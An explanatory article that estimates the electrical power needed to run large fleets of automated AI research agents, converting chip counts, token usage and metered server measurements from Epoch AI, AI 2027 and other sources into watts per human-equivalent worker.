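# Power required to run large populations of automated AI researchers

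## How the power needs of an AI researcher can be calculated

Automated AI researchers are software agents, built on large language models, that develop AI by writing code, launching training runs, reading the results and choosing what to try next. Leading AI companies already give them part of this work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's figure that AI systems finished 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Each agent runs on data-centre chips, which need electricity. How much electricity does one agent need, and could a project get enough to run millions of them?

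The calculation matters because automated researchers can be copied, whereas human organisations have to hire from a pool of people that grows slowly. The United States took seven decades to multiply its researchers a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues think that a fully automated research workforce could grow as much in months or years through more efficient software alone. More chips would add to that growth. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, points out that AI companies can double their chips in a year, while nobody can double the human population that fast. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's computers could already sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's. Epoch AI's rough estimate for OpenAI is similar, at about seven million workers.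 Such companies employ thousands of human researchers. One project could therefore outgrow every human research organisation very quickly, unless a physical constraint such as the supply of electricity prevents it.

### Watts, chips and tokens

A watt (W) is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour (Wh) is the amount of energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A 100 W bulb left on for a full day uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh), so a device that uses 2.4 kWh a day draws an average of 100 W. Epoch AI puts the average American household at 10,500 kWh a year, which is about 29 kWh a day or 1,200 W on average. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, about the output of one large power reactor.

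Most power estimates start from the H100, a processor for AI work that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Nvidia gives its maximum power as 700 W, but a standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip, because it also holds ordinary processors, memory and networking. Cooling and electrical losses in the building add another 10 to 20%. The total, called the chip's all-in power, is between 1,400 and 1,530 W, which Epoch AI rounds to 1,500 W.

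Epoch AI's *Estimation* page reaches the same result by multiplying the chip's rated power by 1.82, to account for the rest of the computing system, and then by the power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is the ratio of a facility's total power to the power of its computing equipment. With a PUE of 1.2, an H100 needs 700 × 1.82 × 1.2 = 1,529 W. The overall multiplier varies between systems. For Nvidia's later GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for equipment outside the server such as network switches, and 1.4 for the building at peak load, or 2.44 in all. Replacing the 1.4 with a PUE of 1.2, the default for operators like Google and Amazon in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, lowers the total to 2.09.

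All of these figures are upper limits. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A project has to secure the full capacity, but its energy use depends on the average, so estimates that confuse the two can be off by a third or more even if their assumptions about AI are correct.

Companies own several kinds of chip, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts Amazon's Trainium2 chip as about two-thirds of an H100. An H100-equivalent is a quantity of computing and has no fixed wattage. Epoch AI's figures imply about 850 W of computing equipment per H100-equivalent at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, and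 about 1,270 W at the Indiana site where Amazon runs Trainium2 chips for Anthropic.

The other half of the calculation is the energy needed to produce text. Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. Running a trained model to produce them is called inference. Each output token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, meaning each learned number used to produce that token. Epoch AI gives an example with 100 billion active parameters, which requires 200 billion operations per token. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but its utilisation, the share of that peak it achieves, is perhaps 10% during inference, largely because the chip spends time waiting for data from memory. One H100 therefore produces about 500 tokens a second, spread over many users. If it draws 70% of its all-in power of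 1,500 W, or 1,050 W, a thousand tokens take about 0.6 Wh. This figure rises roughly in proportion to model size and all-in power, and falls roughly in proportion as utilisation rises. Developers seldom publish the size of their models or the utilisation of their chips.

Input takes less energy per token than output, because a chip can process many input tokens in parallel. Very long inputs are an exception, because the standard design compares every token with every other, and the computation for this grows with the square of the length. Once the model has processed a passage, the system can store the intermediate results in memory, in a KV cache, and reuse them. A cached token is one that the model reads back from this store, which takes less energy than processing it again. Agents rely heavily on caching because at every step of a task they go back over the growing record of their work.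 The amount of electricity that cached tokens use in real sessions is one of the least certain numbers in the subject.

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, lists factors of 1.95 Wh per thousand output tokens, 0.39 Wh per thousand fresh input tokens and 0.039 Wh per thousand cached tokens. The analyst Simon Couch derived these factors from other estimates and did not measure them. They show that an agent's average energy use per token depends on its mix of tokens. If a tenth of the tokens are output, a fifth are fresh input and the rest are cached, the average is 0.3 Wh per thousand. It would be well below that with a larger cached share, and far above it for an agent that mostly wrote new text.

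### What counts as one worker

An AI workday is the amount of AI work that matches what a skilled person does in eight hours. A human-equivalent AI worker is AI capacity that delivers one AI workday every 24 hours, so an agent that delivers three in that time counts as three workers. Counting workers this way is better than counting running agents, because one agent may be much faster than a person and another much slower. Chips can run day and night, so the energy for an AI workday is spread over 24 hours rather than eight.

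The hard part is deciding how much computing matches a person's day of work. One method uses the speed of thought. Epoch AI adopts a figure of around 380 words a minute for human thinking, which is about 500 tokens a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. By this definition, a model does a day's work when it processes 240,000 tokens.

A less arbitrary method is to time skilled people on a task, run the model on the same task and count the tokens it uses. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour workday. Chan and colleagues similarly define the size of an AI workforce as the tokens a developer can generate per day divided by the tokens in one researcher-day. They allow for their figure for tokens per researcher-day to be ten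 times too high or too low.

An older approach compares computers with brains. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. This range is based mainly on estimates of the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, but cautioned readers against putting too much weight on the numbers.

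The estimates below for each method assume that tokens use 0.3 Wh per thousand. The brain-based estimate assumes 10¹⁵ operations per second over an eight-hour shift, run on about five H100s that each draw 1,050 W and achieve a tenth of their peak 8-bit throughput.

| Method | One AI workday | Energy per workday | Average power per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | 240,000 tokens | 0.07 kWh | 3 W |
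| Tokens per finished task | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 0.24 to 2.4 kWh | 10 to 100 W |
| Brain computation | about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations | 42 kWh | 1,750 W |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of almost 600 because the methods measure different things, not because of the electricity supply. The speed-of-thought method assumes that a model's token is worth the same as a token of human inner speech, but there is no reason why the two should be equal. Epoch AI notes that a model can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. On the software tasks, it needs three to thirty times more than that time would suggest.

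In the brain method, Carlsmith's figures apply to a computer that has the right program, which may be very hard to create, and enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy. The figures are not minimums, because the brain's way of doing a task may not be the most efficient. An AI system might need far less computation than a brain to do a researcher's job, or might fail at it even with far more. The number of hours to count is also a choice, and counting the brain's computation for 24 hours a day instead of eight triples the energy.

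Tokens per finished task looks like the best of these measures for estimating electricity use, because data centres use their power to process tokens and a research project needs finished work. However, it covers only tasks that the model can finish. Multiplying the figure for a one-hour task by eight also treats a day's work as eight separate tasks, when an agent on a long task has to keep going back over a growing record.

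Failed attempts also use electricity. To account for this, *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) divides the expert hours that an AI system saves by the energy of all its attempts. An attempt whose output is worse than the human expert's adds to the energy used but saves no time. If each attempt uses the same energy, a model that succeeds half the time therefore needs twice as much energy per workday saved as one that always succeeds. The energy needed also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. The paper compares AI output with that of experts working alone and, separately, with that of experts who use AI. Skilled people with AI tools set a higher standard and take less time, so an AI system has to do more work to match eight hours of theirs.

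### From one worker to a fleet

Whatever the definition, two identities turn it into a demand for power:

Energy per workday = tokens per workday × energy per token

Fleet power = number of workers × (thinking power + experiment power per worker)

Thinking power is the electricity used to run the model that acts as the researcher. It equals the energy per workday from the upper line, divided by 24 hours. Experiment power is the electricity used for the training runs and tests that the researcher orders.

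Suppose an automated researcher's workday takes 10 million tokens, a little above the top of the range for finished tasks, which leaves some room for text that the agent re-reads. At 0.3 Wh per thousand tokens, the workday uses 3 kWh. Averaged over 24 hours, that is 125 W, about a tenth of what an American household draws, so a million such workers need 125 MW. Bahi states the same rule for whole populations, with average power equal to the number of people times their daily energy, divided by 24 hours. Each kilowatt-hour in a workday therefore adds about 42 MW per million workers.

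The 125 MW figure is an average, so at 60 to 80% use of capacity, the project would have to secure between 156 and 208 MW. Epoch AI put the total facility power of one building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 147 MW, so a million AI researchers who did nothing but think would need somewhat more than one such building.

The researchers would also use power to run experiments. If each kept one H100 busy around the clock, at the full 1,500 W, fleet power would rise from 125 MW to 1,625 MW, and thinking would account for less than a tenth of the total. One H100 per researcher is an illustrative figure, but a forecast that omits experiments may leave out most of the power required. Two forecasts with the same token count can still differ tenfold in their power estimates.

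A power estimate depends on what it counts. Bahi divides what an estimate may include into five categories: the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle reserve machines, the building's overhead, and the manufacture of the hardware. All but manufacture are part of a data centre's electricity use, so an estimate that covers only the chips must be raised before it can be compared with one that covers the whole building.

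### Three limits on growth

A project can't keep adding AI workers forever. It reaches the energy limit when it has chips and useful work for more workers but no electricity for them, and the chip limit when it has the electricity and the work but no chips. It reaches the research limit when more workers add little progress because experiments, ideas or coordination hold them back.

All-in power per chip determines how many chips a given power supply can run. At 1,500 W each, a gigawatt supports about 670,000 H100s. A project with a gigawatt is limited by chips if it has fewer than that, and by power if it has more. With more efficient chips, the same gigawatt supports more computing.

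The research limit has no such conversion rate. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow an automated research workforce: diminishing returns as the easy discoveries run out and researchers duplicate one another's work, limits on computing for experiments and on training data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. Computing for experiments is part of the research limit, but it also depends on chips and power. A project may have enough chips to run a million agents but none left to test their ideas. Extra agents would then add little, and the project would appear to have hit the research limit, even though more chips, and the power to run them, would let it progress again.

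## Estimates that divide a stock of AI chips among workers

One way to estimate power per worker is to start with the chips a company already runs, work out how many workers they could support, and divide the chips' total power by that number. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), written for Epoch AI, takes the first two steps. It gives no power figure, so the watts and kilowatt-hours that follow are conversions of its result.

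### OpenAI's chips in 2025

Denain and colleagues used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s. About 44% of it, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, ran models for users. The rest went to training and experiments.

They estimated this fleet's daily output from the hardware and from usage. For the hardware estimate, they assumed that the chips run at 5% to 30% of their peak speed, which comes to about 10²⁵ operations a day. They estimated that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations and the fleet can produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, they started with the 4 billion or so messages that ChatGPT was handling each day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus 25% for developers who connect their own software to the models, usage comes to 20 trillion tokens a day.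 The usage estimate counts only the tokens that people requested, which may be fewer than the chips could have produced.

A mixture of the two approaches has a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google was processing 980 trillion a month in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, so the order of magnitude is probably right.

The number of workers then depends on how many tokens make up a workday. If a workday takes 240,000 tokens, a figure based on the speed of human thought, the fleet supports 80 million workers. GPT-5 needs 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day's worth of software tasks, based on tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete. At that rate, the fleet supports 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches because the value of a model's token varies with the task. Its median estimate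 is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

At an all-in power of 1,500 W per chip, 480,000 H100s need 720 MW. Divided among 7 million workers, that is about 100 W each.

| Workers on the same chips | Basis | Energy per workday | Average power per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | Top of the 90% interval | 0.06 kWh | 2.4 W |
| 80 million | Speed of thought | 0.2 kWh | 9 W |
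| 24 million | 0.8 million tokens per workday | 0.7 kWh | 30 W |
| 7 million | Median | 2.5 kWh | 103 W |
| 2.4 million | 8 million tokens per workday | 7.2 kWh | 300 W |
| 400,000 | Bottom of the 90% interval | 43 kWh | 1,800 W |

Power per worker depends on how many workers each chip can support, which is about 15 at the median. It does not depend on the size of the fleet, because doubling the chips doubles both the workers and the total power. An error in the chip count therefore changes the estimated number of workers but not the power per worker, while an error in tokens per workday changes both.

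The chip count has changed a lot. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's stock at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with its computing for the year split about evenly between inference and research. At 15 workers per chip, half of that stock could support about 13 million workers, and all of it about 25 million.

The assumption of 1,500 W per chip is probably a little high, because OpenAI's fleet includes newer chips that do more computing per watt. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of capacity for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says this figure most likely covers only the computing equipment, which works out to about 1,090 W per H100-equivalent. Adding 20% for the building gives 1,310 W, which lowers the median worker's power requirement from 103 W to 90 W, a change much smaller than the uncertainty about tokens.

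This does not mean that OpenAI could have employed 7 million automated researchers, because Epoch AI counted only tasks that GPT-5 could do. People can do many tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do with any amount of computing, and those tasks have no token count to divide by. The method gives only the power a worker would need if a model of that size, using that many tokens, could do the job.

The token range also comes from software tasks that take about an hour, and research that lasts for days or weeks involves more re-reading. The lower half of the table therefore looks more relevant for automated researchers built on models like GPT-5.

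### The same chips measured against a brain

Earlier forecasts often divided a stock of computing power by that of a human brain. Epoch AI did the same for OpenAI, using 10¹⁵ operations per second, which Carlsmith thought was more likely than not enough to match a brain. At that rate, a brain performs 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 10²⁵ operations a day support about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Dividing 720 MW among them gives each 6 to 7 kW, or 150 to 170 kWh a day.

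(Epoch AI describes this count as around 500 times smaller than its own, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. The larger ratio would fit the published abstract of the piece, in which Denain and colleagues write of "tens of millions" of workers.)

With only eight hours of brain computation per workday, each worker needs between 2.1 and 2.4 kW, or 50 to 58 kWh per workday.

Even this figure is hard to reconcile with the computation that current models use. GPT-5's 0.8 to 8 million tokens take between 8 × 10¹⁶ and 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, while a brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second performs 2.9 × 10¹⁹ in eight hours. On the software tasks it can finish, GPT-5 therefore needs between 6 and 360 times less computation than the brain estimate suggests. Research might need more computation than those tasks do, but the brain figure is not much reason to think so. The figure is most useful for showing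 how high power per worker could go if future automated researchers needed much larger models or much longer thinking.

### Working backwards from prices

In *Compute as People*, Milkweed started from prices instead of guessing the size of any model. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use at public prices seemed to match 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 an hour. Milkweed put the cost of renting an H100 from Amazon at about $12 an hour, and concluded that half an hour of H100 time does the work of one expert hour on tasks that models can already do.

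An eight-hour workday then takes four H100-hours. At 1,500 W that is 6 kWh, or 250 W per worker.

Milkweed applied the ratio to all the world's AI chips, about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and got 8 million hours of labour every hour. That is equivalent to 8 million people working at once, or under 1% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers. Because the chips can run around the clock, they would complete 24 million eight-hour workdays every day, equivalent to the output of 24 million human workers, while drawing 6 GW in total.

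The weak step in this estimate is the price of $12 per H100-hour. Epoch AI reports that one-year H100 rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024. At $2, the same $6 would rent three hours of H100 time instead of half an hour, and a workday would take 36 kWh, or 1,500 W per worker. That is too high, because the price of model use includes the developer's profit as well as the cost of the chips. If half the price is profit, a workday takes 18 kWh, or 750 W per worker. Estimates that convert prices to electricity this way can easily be wrong by a factor of five, because the profit margins on both model use and chip rental are unknown.

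Milkweed also cites a count of tokens on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR compared agents with human experts. An agent used an average of about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in an eight-hour run. With Couch's energy factors for each kind of token, the run takes about 12 kWh if the system processes all of the input afresh and about 2 kWh if it reads all of it from a cache. Averaged over 24 hours, that is 510 W or 90 W. Eight hours of an agent's work may not equal eight hours of an expert's, so these aren't figures per AI workday. But the token counts come from AI research rather than general software work, and nearly all the tokens are text the agent reads.

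### How much the length of the text matters

Chips produce far fewer tokens when each request includes a long text, which a count of chips and tokens leaves out. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the clearest numbers on this effect. It estimates how many tokens 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell processors, about 40% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

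These processors sit in racks of 72. At each step of writing, a rack reads the model's 500 GB of parameters from memory and produces the next token for every user it is serving. The users share that reading, so adding users lowers the energy per token. But the rack must read each user's KV cache separately, and the cache grows with the length of the text. The rack also has to process the input before writing anything, and the computation this takes grows faster than the input's length. In Epoch AI's basic model, adding users improves a rack's efficiency up to about 870 users when inputs are 8,000 tokens long, but only up to about 130 when they are 25,000.

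Epoch AI's calculation included two common ways to increase output. A rack can process one batch's input while it waits for memory on another. A small model can propose several tokens for the large one to check all at once, which raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The theoretical speeds were on average about five times those measured in 111 benchmark runs of the previous Kimi version, so Epoch AI corrected its results to fit those runs.

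Epoch AI's per-chip figures imply about 7.3 GW for the computing equipment, or 8.7 GW with 20% added for the buildings. The table converts the output into power per worker, assuming each worker produces 2.5 million output tokens per workday, the geometric mean of the endpoints of the range for tasks GPT-5 finished.

| Input tokens per 1,000 written | Output of all 3.4 million processors | Energy per 1,000 output tokens | Energy per workday | Average power per worker |
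|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion a second | 0.12 Wh | 0.3 kWh | 13 W |
| 25,000 | 6 billion a second | 0.4 Wh | 1 kWh | 42 W |
| 128,000 | 500 million a second | 4.9 Wh | 12 kWh | 500 W |

Even with the same model, chips and amount of writing, power per worker can vary about fortyfold depending on how much each worker reads. The processors could support about 200 million workers in the middle case, but only about 17 million with the longest inputs.

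It is unclear which row best describes an automated researcher. Coding requests average about 25,000 input tokens, but Epoch AI notes that sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand. The last row is probably too high for a well-run agent, because Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange in which the whole input had to be processed, whereas an agent could reuse most of its cache from the previous step. However, the researchers may need a larger model. Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025, and Epoch AI guesses that it is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. A project would presumably want its researchers to be at least as good as the best public model, so each token could use more energy than the table shows.

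### The AI 2027 forecast

Forecasters have used the same division to predict the size of future AI workforces. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) provides the estimates behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company automates its AI research during 2027. Dean expected that by the end of that year, the leading company would use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed.

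The same document puts the company's total power at about 10 GW in December 2027. If power divides in proportion to computing, the copies use 600 MW, or 600 W each. Each copy thinks at 50 times human speed, so this is 12 W per human-speed equivalent. In 24 hours, a copy does 150 eight-hour days of thinking, so the million copies count as 150 million human-equivalent workers. Each worker needs 4 W for 24 hours, or about 0.1 kWh per workday.

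This is 25 times lower than the 100 W from Epoch AI's count, mostly because the two estimates define a workday differently. Dean measured work by thinking speed and assumed that a human thinks at 10 words a second, which comes to about 384,000 tokens in eight hours. If a workday took 8 million tokens, the top of the range for GPT-5, each worker would need about 80 W, and the million copies would do the work of 7 million people instead of 150 million.

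The rest depends on technical progress that Dean expected during 2027. Over the year, the average model in use shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while becoming far more capable, and the company designs its own inference chips. For the start of 2027, Dean forecasts 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second on 400,000 H100-equivalents. At Dean's figure of 550 W per H100-equivalent, that is about 730 W per copy and 14 W per worker. The averages for the last quarter, 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, still give over 9 W per worker, so the headline figure of 4 W is the optimistic end of the forecast.

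Running copies faster also lowers the chips' total output. In one of Dean's examples, a thousand of the company's inference chips run a 10-trillion-parameter model and can serve either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or a thousand copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast copies think 30 times faster, but the chips produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens in total, because far fewer copies share each reading of the model. If the chips draw the same power in both cases, each workday of output from the fast copies takes about 15 times as much electricity. A project might well accept this to finish sooner, since some research steps have to happen in sequence. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI does not account for speed.

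In this forecast, experiments would use much more power than running the copies. Dean gives experiments 35% of the company's computing, or about 3.5 GW, and the copies 6%, or 600 MW. He limits the copies to 6% because running more would leave too little computing to test their ideas.

The forecast's chip numbers seem to have held up well. Dean expected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then and that about 16 million were in operation. Dean assumed that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, but it roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI (2026) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was still growing about 2.5-fold a year.

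Dean's power estimates look too low. Dean expected AI data centres to need 15 GW in 2025, whereas Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW. Much of the gap comes from the power per chip. Dean allowed 1,000 W for an H100 and its share of the data centre, compared with Epoch AI's figure of about 1,500 W. For Blackwell chips, Dean allowed 680 W per H100-equivalent, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 990 W. If Dean's estimate for 2027 chips is too low by the same proportion, a copy would need 900 W instead of 600 W, and a worker 6 W instead of 4 W. The 10 GW total is still plausible, since OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, but that much power would support only about two-thirds of the computing that Dean expected.

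AI capabilities have also arrived later than in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the scenario's authors, found that progress on its quantitative measures in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. This slower pace makes a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027 less likely, but it doesn't much affect the power each copy would need.

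### Aschenbrenner's hundred million

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast a workforce of perhaps 100 million automated researchers. His calculation is in footnotes to "From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected tens of millions of GPUs by 2027, measured in equivalents of the A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, and assumed each would cost about $1 an hour. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo cost $0.03 per thousand tokens, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens. At that rate, around 30 million A100s would produce a trillion tokens an hour. He took human thought to be 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips could do the thinking of nearly 200 million people. He set aside half of them for experiments, which leaves enough for roughly 100 million researchers.

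Based on Epoch AI's figures, an A100 needs about 1,100 W, including its share of the server, network and building. An A100 generating 33,000 tokens an hour supports 5.5 of Aschenbrenner's researchers, at 200 W each. Each researcher works day and night and so counts as three workers, which brings the power to 67 W per worker, or 1.6 kWh per workday. The half of the fleet used for the researchers' thinking would draw about 17 GW. Blackwell chips would need less than a third of that power for the same computing, or about 20 W per worker.

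Some of his inputs have held up well. Epoch AI's estimates put OpenAI on course to quadruple its computing again in 2026, to more than 20 million A100-equivalents by the end of the year. He also assumed that the price per token of the best models would stay roughly flat, and Epoch AI's price comparison lists GPT-5.5 at $30 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-4 Turbo.

His other two numbers were far too low. At 6,000 tokens an hour, a workday takes 48,000 tokens, but GPT-5 uses at least 17 times that on software tasks, and sometimes more than 150 times. His prices also implied that an A100 produces only nine tokens a second. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's fleet implies about 460 per H100-equivalent, or around 145 for each A100's worth of computing, which is 16 times more. These errors largely cancel because the first raises the estimated number of workers and the second lowers it.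 Fifteen million A100s are equal to about 4.7 million H100s, which would support about 70 million workers at Epoch AI's ratio of 15 per H100. That is within a factor of four of the roughly 250 million that Situational Awareness implies for the same chips.

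## Electricity measured on servers and inferred from coding-agent sessions

Dividing a stock of chips among AI workers requires guesses about how many tokens each chip produces and how much power it draws. Researchers can measure both on their own servers, but nobody outside the leading AI companies can meter the servers that run those companies' models. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) found that no major provider publishes its energy use per token. The best substitute is the token record that a coding agent keeps on its user's computer, from which a few people have estimated electricity use.

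### Joules per token on metered servers

A joule (J) is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second, so 1 J per token is about 0.28 Wh per thousand tokens. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of 46 models on Nvidia's H100s and its later Blackwell-generation B200s. Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, used 0.15 J per output token when a single B200 handled 512 chat requests at once. When it reasoned through hard science questions, it used 0.31 J per token. The longer answers took up more memory, so the chip could handle only 128 requests at once.

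Processing requests together in large batches saves energy because a chip draws a lot of power even when lightly loaded. According to figures in *The 1/W Law* (2026), an H100 draws 43% of its rated power when idle and 86% when busy. Filling the batch therefore doubles the power but multiplies the output many times. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five.

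Each request in a large batch, however, waits longer for its next token. A company that wants to run a model faster can use smaller batches or split the model across more chips, but both usually use more energy. In the same tests, adding B200s without enlarging the batch always raised the energy per token, and it reduced the delay in 81% of cases. Extra chips save energy only when their memory makes room for a much bigger batch. For example, a second H100 let OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B handle 2,048 requests at once instead of 64, which lowered its minimum energy per token by 68%.

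Batching also saves less as contexts grow, as Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 implied. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, using models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Batches of 16 cut the smallest model's energy per token by a factor of 11 when each request began with 512 tokens, but only by a factor of 3.7 when it began with 4,096. The tokens a model generates also lengthen the context and have the same effect. An 8-billion-parameter model used 0.55 J per token in answers of 128 tokens and 2.4 J per token in answers of 8,192.

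Those figures are higher than those for Qwen 3 32B, a model four times the size, probably because the batches were smaller and the tests used research software instead of software built for serving many users. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that two serving programs used 25 to 40% less energy per token than the standard research software. It also found that energy per token grows more slowly than model size. In Meta's Llama 3 family, it rose 7.3-fold between the 1-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models. The number of active parameters matters more than the total. A Qwen 3 model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, used 3.6 times less energy per token than the 32-billion-parameter version, which uses all of its parameters.

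Agents don't always fit this pattern. *Characterizing Performance-Energy Trade-offs of Large Language Models in Multi-Request Workflows* (2026) includes a test in which several agents wrote and reviewed code together. The agents used the least energy per token with a batch size of one, because larger batches caused queues and broke up the cached text.

Most of these measurements cover only the AI chips. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a whole server with two Blackwell chips, running the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B. The AI chips used 55 to 59% of the electricity, and ordinary processors, fans and power conversion used most of the rest. The server used 0.92 J per output token with up to about 20 chat requests in progress, and 29.8 J per output token when working on one maths problem at a time.

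The table shows these results as data-centre electricity for a worker who writes 2.5 million tokens per workday, the middle of the range for software tasks that GPT-5 could finish. The calculation uses an assumed 60% share of data-centre electricity for AI chips, within the 50 to 70% range that Chung and colleagues give. It adds 20% to the whole-server measurements to cover the building's other electricity use.

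| Model and work | Requests at once | Metered energy per output token | Energy per workday | Average power per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, chat | 512 | 0.15 J (chip) | 0.17 kWh | 7 W |
| Qwen 3 32B, science questions | 128 | 0.31 J (chip) | 0.36 kWh | 15 W |
| Qwen 3 235B, science questions | Large batch on four B200s | 0.4 J (chips) | 0.46 kWh | 19 W |
| Qwen3.8-27B, chat | Up to about 20 | 0.92 J (server) | 0.8 kWh | 32 W |
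| Qwen3.8-27B, maths | 1 | 29.8 J (server) | 25 kWh | 1,030 W |

The leading commercial models are probably larger than any of these. The requests were also short compared with an agent's, so the table leaves out most of the reading an AI researcher would do.

### One coding agent with a server to itself

Luo and colleagues also metered the same server while it ran a coding agent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests that check each fix. No other users shared the server. It drew 1,406 W on average and used 0.83 kWh per task, which implies that a task took about 35 minutes and 51,000 output tokens. The server used 58 J per output token, 63 times as much as when it was full of chat requests.

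The agent had the server to itself, took longer over each step as its context grew, and spent much of its time waiting. Nearly half of its tool calls were shell commands, which often ran tests. During tool calls, the two AI chips' power draw fell from about 800 W to 150 W, but the CPUs kept working.

If such a task takes a developer 15 minutes to an hour, an eight-hour workday holds 8 to 32 of them. With 20% added for the building, that work needs 8 to 32 kWh, or 330 to 1,330 W per worker averaged over 24 hours. Failed tasks would raise these figures.

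A company with many agents would let others use the chips while one waited for its tests. If the agent's output had used as little energy per token as the chat requests did, the same workday would have taken only 0.13 to 0.5 kWh, or 5 to 21 W. A real agent would need more, because chat requests involve far less re-reading. The same model on the same server could therefore need anywhere from tens of watts per worker to more than a thousand, depending mainly on how busy the operator keeps the chips.

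### Why a chat prompt says little about an agent

The best-known figure for AI energy use is Google's 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps in 2025. Google measured this on its own servers and included idle machines and cooling as well as the chips. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo et al., 2026) reports a similar calculated median of 0.31 Wh for large models that run efficiently at scale. It also reports that several prominent estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they assumed conditions unlike those in commercial data centres.

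Google didn't say how many tokens its median prompt involved. Simon Couch also points out in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026) that Google calculated the median in an unusual way. It ranked its models by average energy per prompt, then reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt.

A chat prompt usually leads to one reply, while a prompt to an agent starts a loop in which the model repeatedly calls tools, such as a command that opens a file, and processes the whole conversation again at every step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens used by eight models working as agents on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with four runs of each task. On average, a task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat conversation about code.

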